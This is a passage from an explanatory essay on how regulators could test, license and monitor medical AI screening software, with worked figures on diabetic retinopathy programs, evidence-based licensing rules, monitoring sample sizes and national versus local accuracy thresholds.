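The regulator can grant larger licences for stronger evidence, for instance covering ten clinics at first and the whole country later, provided that a useless product's licence is worth no more than C on average. The licence's value divided by C is what statisticians call an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the product is useless. Bates and colleagues prove that these schemes, and no others, give the best worst-case result for a regulator that has no idea how many applicants are knowingly submitting useless products.

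They also apply the rule to a simplified version of FDA drug approval, assuming trials cost $50 million in total. When a drug must succeed in two independent trials, an ineffective drug passes 0.0625% of the time, and submitting it is profitable only if approval is worth more than about $80 billion. If success in either of two trials were enough, which is looser than the agency's usual practice, the break-even value would fall to about $1 billion.

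The model's weak point is its assumption that providers know how good their products are. A company that mistakenly believes its poor product is good will submit it, even if submitting a useless product would lose money on average. Risk-averse companies are less of a problem because they are even less inclined to submit products they know are poor, although some with good products may not submit them either. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) examines that case. The rule also doesn't set the acceptance threshold. It limits how often products below 80% sensitivity are accepted, but someone else has to decide that 80% is the right level.

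### Paying the testers

The NHS and two charities, the Health Foundation and Wellcome, funded the London comparison but had no role in its design or analysis. Several of the researchers had received fees from drug or eye equipment companies, but the team had no commercial interest in any of the programs. NIST's 2021 report on face recognition thanks US homeland security and border agencies for their support and collaboration. Those agencies use face recognition, so they have a reason to want accurate results, though perhaps less reason to care about a traveller whom the software wrongly stops.

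A tester's interests can change after the first test. According to The Ophthalmologist's *World-first platform sets new standard for fair and transparent AI evaluation*, the London team now hopes its platform will be used nationally to run approved programs on photographs sent in by screening centres. This could make retesting easy, because the tester would always have the current version and fresh data. But the platform would need approved programs to run, so its operator would want at least some programs to pass. A separate body should therefore set the pass mark, and any testing fee should be the same whether a program passes or fails.

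Regulators can also grow too close to the industry they oversee, as some European supervisors' lenient treatment of large local banks suggests. Publishing every result by name, as NIST and the London team did, would make favouritism easier to spot. It wouldn't prevent a regulator from quietly choosing a threshold that an important company could meet, which is another reason to publish the threshold and its justification before the test.

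### Deciding how much a missed case matters

Based on the London results, using EyeArt instead of MONA would have found about 3,400 more cases of referable disease and sent about 52,000 more visits to human graders, or 15 for each extra case. Using NEC instead of EyeArt would have found only about 120 more cases and sent another 50,000 visits to graders, or roughly 400 for each extra case.

A panel could decide before the test how many extra gradings it would accept to find one more case. Among these three programs, a panel that accepted 10 would choose MONA, one that accepted 50 would choose EyeArt, and one that accepted 500 would choose NEC. The panel should include people with diabetes, who risk losing sight if the software misses disease, and graders, who would do the extra work. It should also hear what kinds of disease the programs miss. About three-quarters of the referable cases were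 of the mildest kind, and missing one does less harm if the next screening catches it.

So far, the public has been able to comment but not to decide. The UK National Screening Committee opened a consultation in May and accepted responses until 3 August (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence in the diabetic eye*, 2026). Consultations are cheap and open to everyone, but companies and professional bodies usually have more time to respond than patients do. A panel costs more, and its members would need help to understand how an extra 50,000 gradings would affect waiting times.

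### Checking what happens in use

The committee announced that it did not currently recommend automated grading in the screening programme. Its reviewers had concluded in March that some programs were accurate enough, but that there was too little evidence on two other criteria, value for money and the effect on patients and services. No study had followed the proposed pathway from software to second and third graders. Graders may become less careful, for example, if software sends them many more images of healthy eyes. The reviewers recommended trying the best programs in live screening, which is the only way to measure such effects.

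Monitoring also requires large samples. Suppose an update reduces a program's sensitivity for proliferative disease from 98% to 94%, and 1% of patients have the disease. In a centre with 20,000 visits a year, missed cases rise from 4 to 12. If graders recheck 10% of the patients the program clears, they will find on average 0.4 missed cases before the update and 1.2 after it, too few to reveal the change. Across 2 million visits, slightly fewer than England's programme had in 2017–18, they would find 40 before and 120 after. Centres therefore have to pool their results, and the body needs the power to make them report. The reviewers also suggest rechecking more than 10% at first.

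A failed check needs a consequence agreed in advance. NIST's results have none apart from publicity. The screening committee advises ministers, so its refusal to recommend the software matters much more. But Scotland has for years used a program called iGradingM for the first look at its photographs, and the committee's reviewers reported that it was less sensitive than human graders to retinopathy of any kind. That might be acceptable if the cases it misses are mostly mild. A service that has let its graders go can't easily switch the software off, so a contract should require enough trained staff to take over while the provider fixes its program.

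### Old tests and different places

The London photographs date from 2021 and 2022, the results appeared in November 2025, and the consultation closed in August 2026. Companies may well have replaced some of the tested versions by now. Such delays are a serious objection to independent testing, because a slow body can block a better version or keep approving one that no longer exists. The remedy is to give each approval an expiry date and rerun the test on recent photographs whenever a provider changes its software. Reruns should cost much less than the first test if the secure system and the human grades are already in place, as they are in a screening programme that grades new photographs every day.

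Delay also costs money. Earlier work by some of the London researchers estimated that using software for the first look could save the NHS £8 million to £10 million a year. The estimate is old and assumes annual screening of about 2 million people, but it gives a sense of how much a country could spend on testing before the cost outweighed the benefit.

A single test result can also be a poor guide to how a program will perform on local patients. Remidio's sensitivity was 87.0% overall but 82.2% for patients aged 75 and over, so a program that meets an 85% threshold in London might miss it in a seaside town with many retired people. Other countries may need their own tests. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* reports a comparison of four commercial programs, three of them from companies in the London test, on photographs from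 Tanzania.

### One national threshold or a national minimum

A national body could require every deployer to use the same threshold, or it could set a minimum and let deployers be stricter. The second design seems to combine independent protection with local knowledge, but how much it adds depends on how deployers would use that freedom.

In a hypothetical example, a missed case does 10 units of harm at each of two hospitals. A false alarm does 1 unit at hospital A and 4 at hospital B, where the follow-up test is riskier. The best cut-offs under the earlier cost formula are 9% for A and 29% for B. However, each hospital bears only 2 of the 10 units of harm from a missed case but all the harm from a false alarm.

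| | Hospital A's cut-off | Hospital B's cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Best for everyone | 9% | 29% |
| Hospitals choose freely | 33% | 67% |
| Single national cut-off of 9% | 9% | 9% |
| National maximum of 29%, with free choice below it | 29% | 29% |

(A lower cut-off catches more cases, so a minimum level of protection takes the form of a maximum cut-off.)

The single cut-off is right for hospital A but too low for hospital B. The maximum of 29% is right for B, but A also moves to 29%, because it wants 33% and can't go higher. When every deployer wants to be laxer than the maximum allows, the maximum becomes the national threshold in practice, and local choice adds nothing. Local choice helps only if some deployers want to be stricter than the maximum requires, as hospital A would if it counted all the harm to its patients.

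The limit therefore suits hospitals better than employers or lenders, who bear little of the harm when they wrongly reject someone. For employers and lenders, a regulator could set the weight given to each kind of error and require them to work out their own cut-offs from those weights. Cut-offs could still differ between places, but only for reasons the regulator had accepted.

A limit must also apply to the error that deployers tend to neglect. For police face search, that means capping false matches rather than requiring a minimum share of suspects to be found. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, a 3% cap would have allowed police to use a cut-off of 0.80 or higher. If the cap applied to each group separately, police would have to choose 0.85 or 0.90, because 0.80 produced false matches in 9.9% of searches for Black women.

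In eye screening, a national minimum of 95% sensitivity would let centres choose among EyeArt, EyeCheckup and NEC. A centre short of graders could pick EyeArt, and one with spare staff could pick NEC and find a few more cases. The national body would run the large test once, since no single centre could easily repeat it. Each centre would then check what it can measure quickly, such as how many patients the software flags and how old they are.

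Current practice is a reasonable starting point for the minimum. Schnurr would use the average accuracy of people doing the same task. This can be measured as in the London comparison, which scored the first human graders on the same visits as the software. Regulators already use minimums elsewhere, including the FDA's special controls for some skin cancer aids and the Basel output floor for bank capital. Some deployers will have good reasons to go below the minimum. In a region with no trained graders, a program that catches 84% of referable disease is far better than no screening. The body could allow exceptions, as Schnurr proposes for providers, if the deployer proves that patients would be worse off without the system and agrees to report their outcomes.
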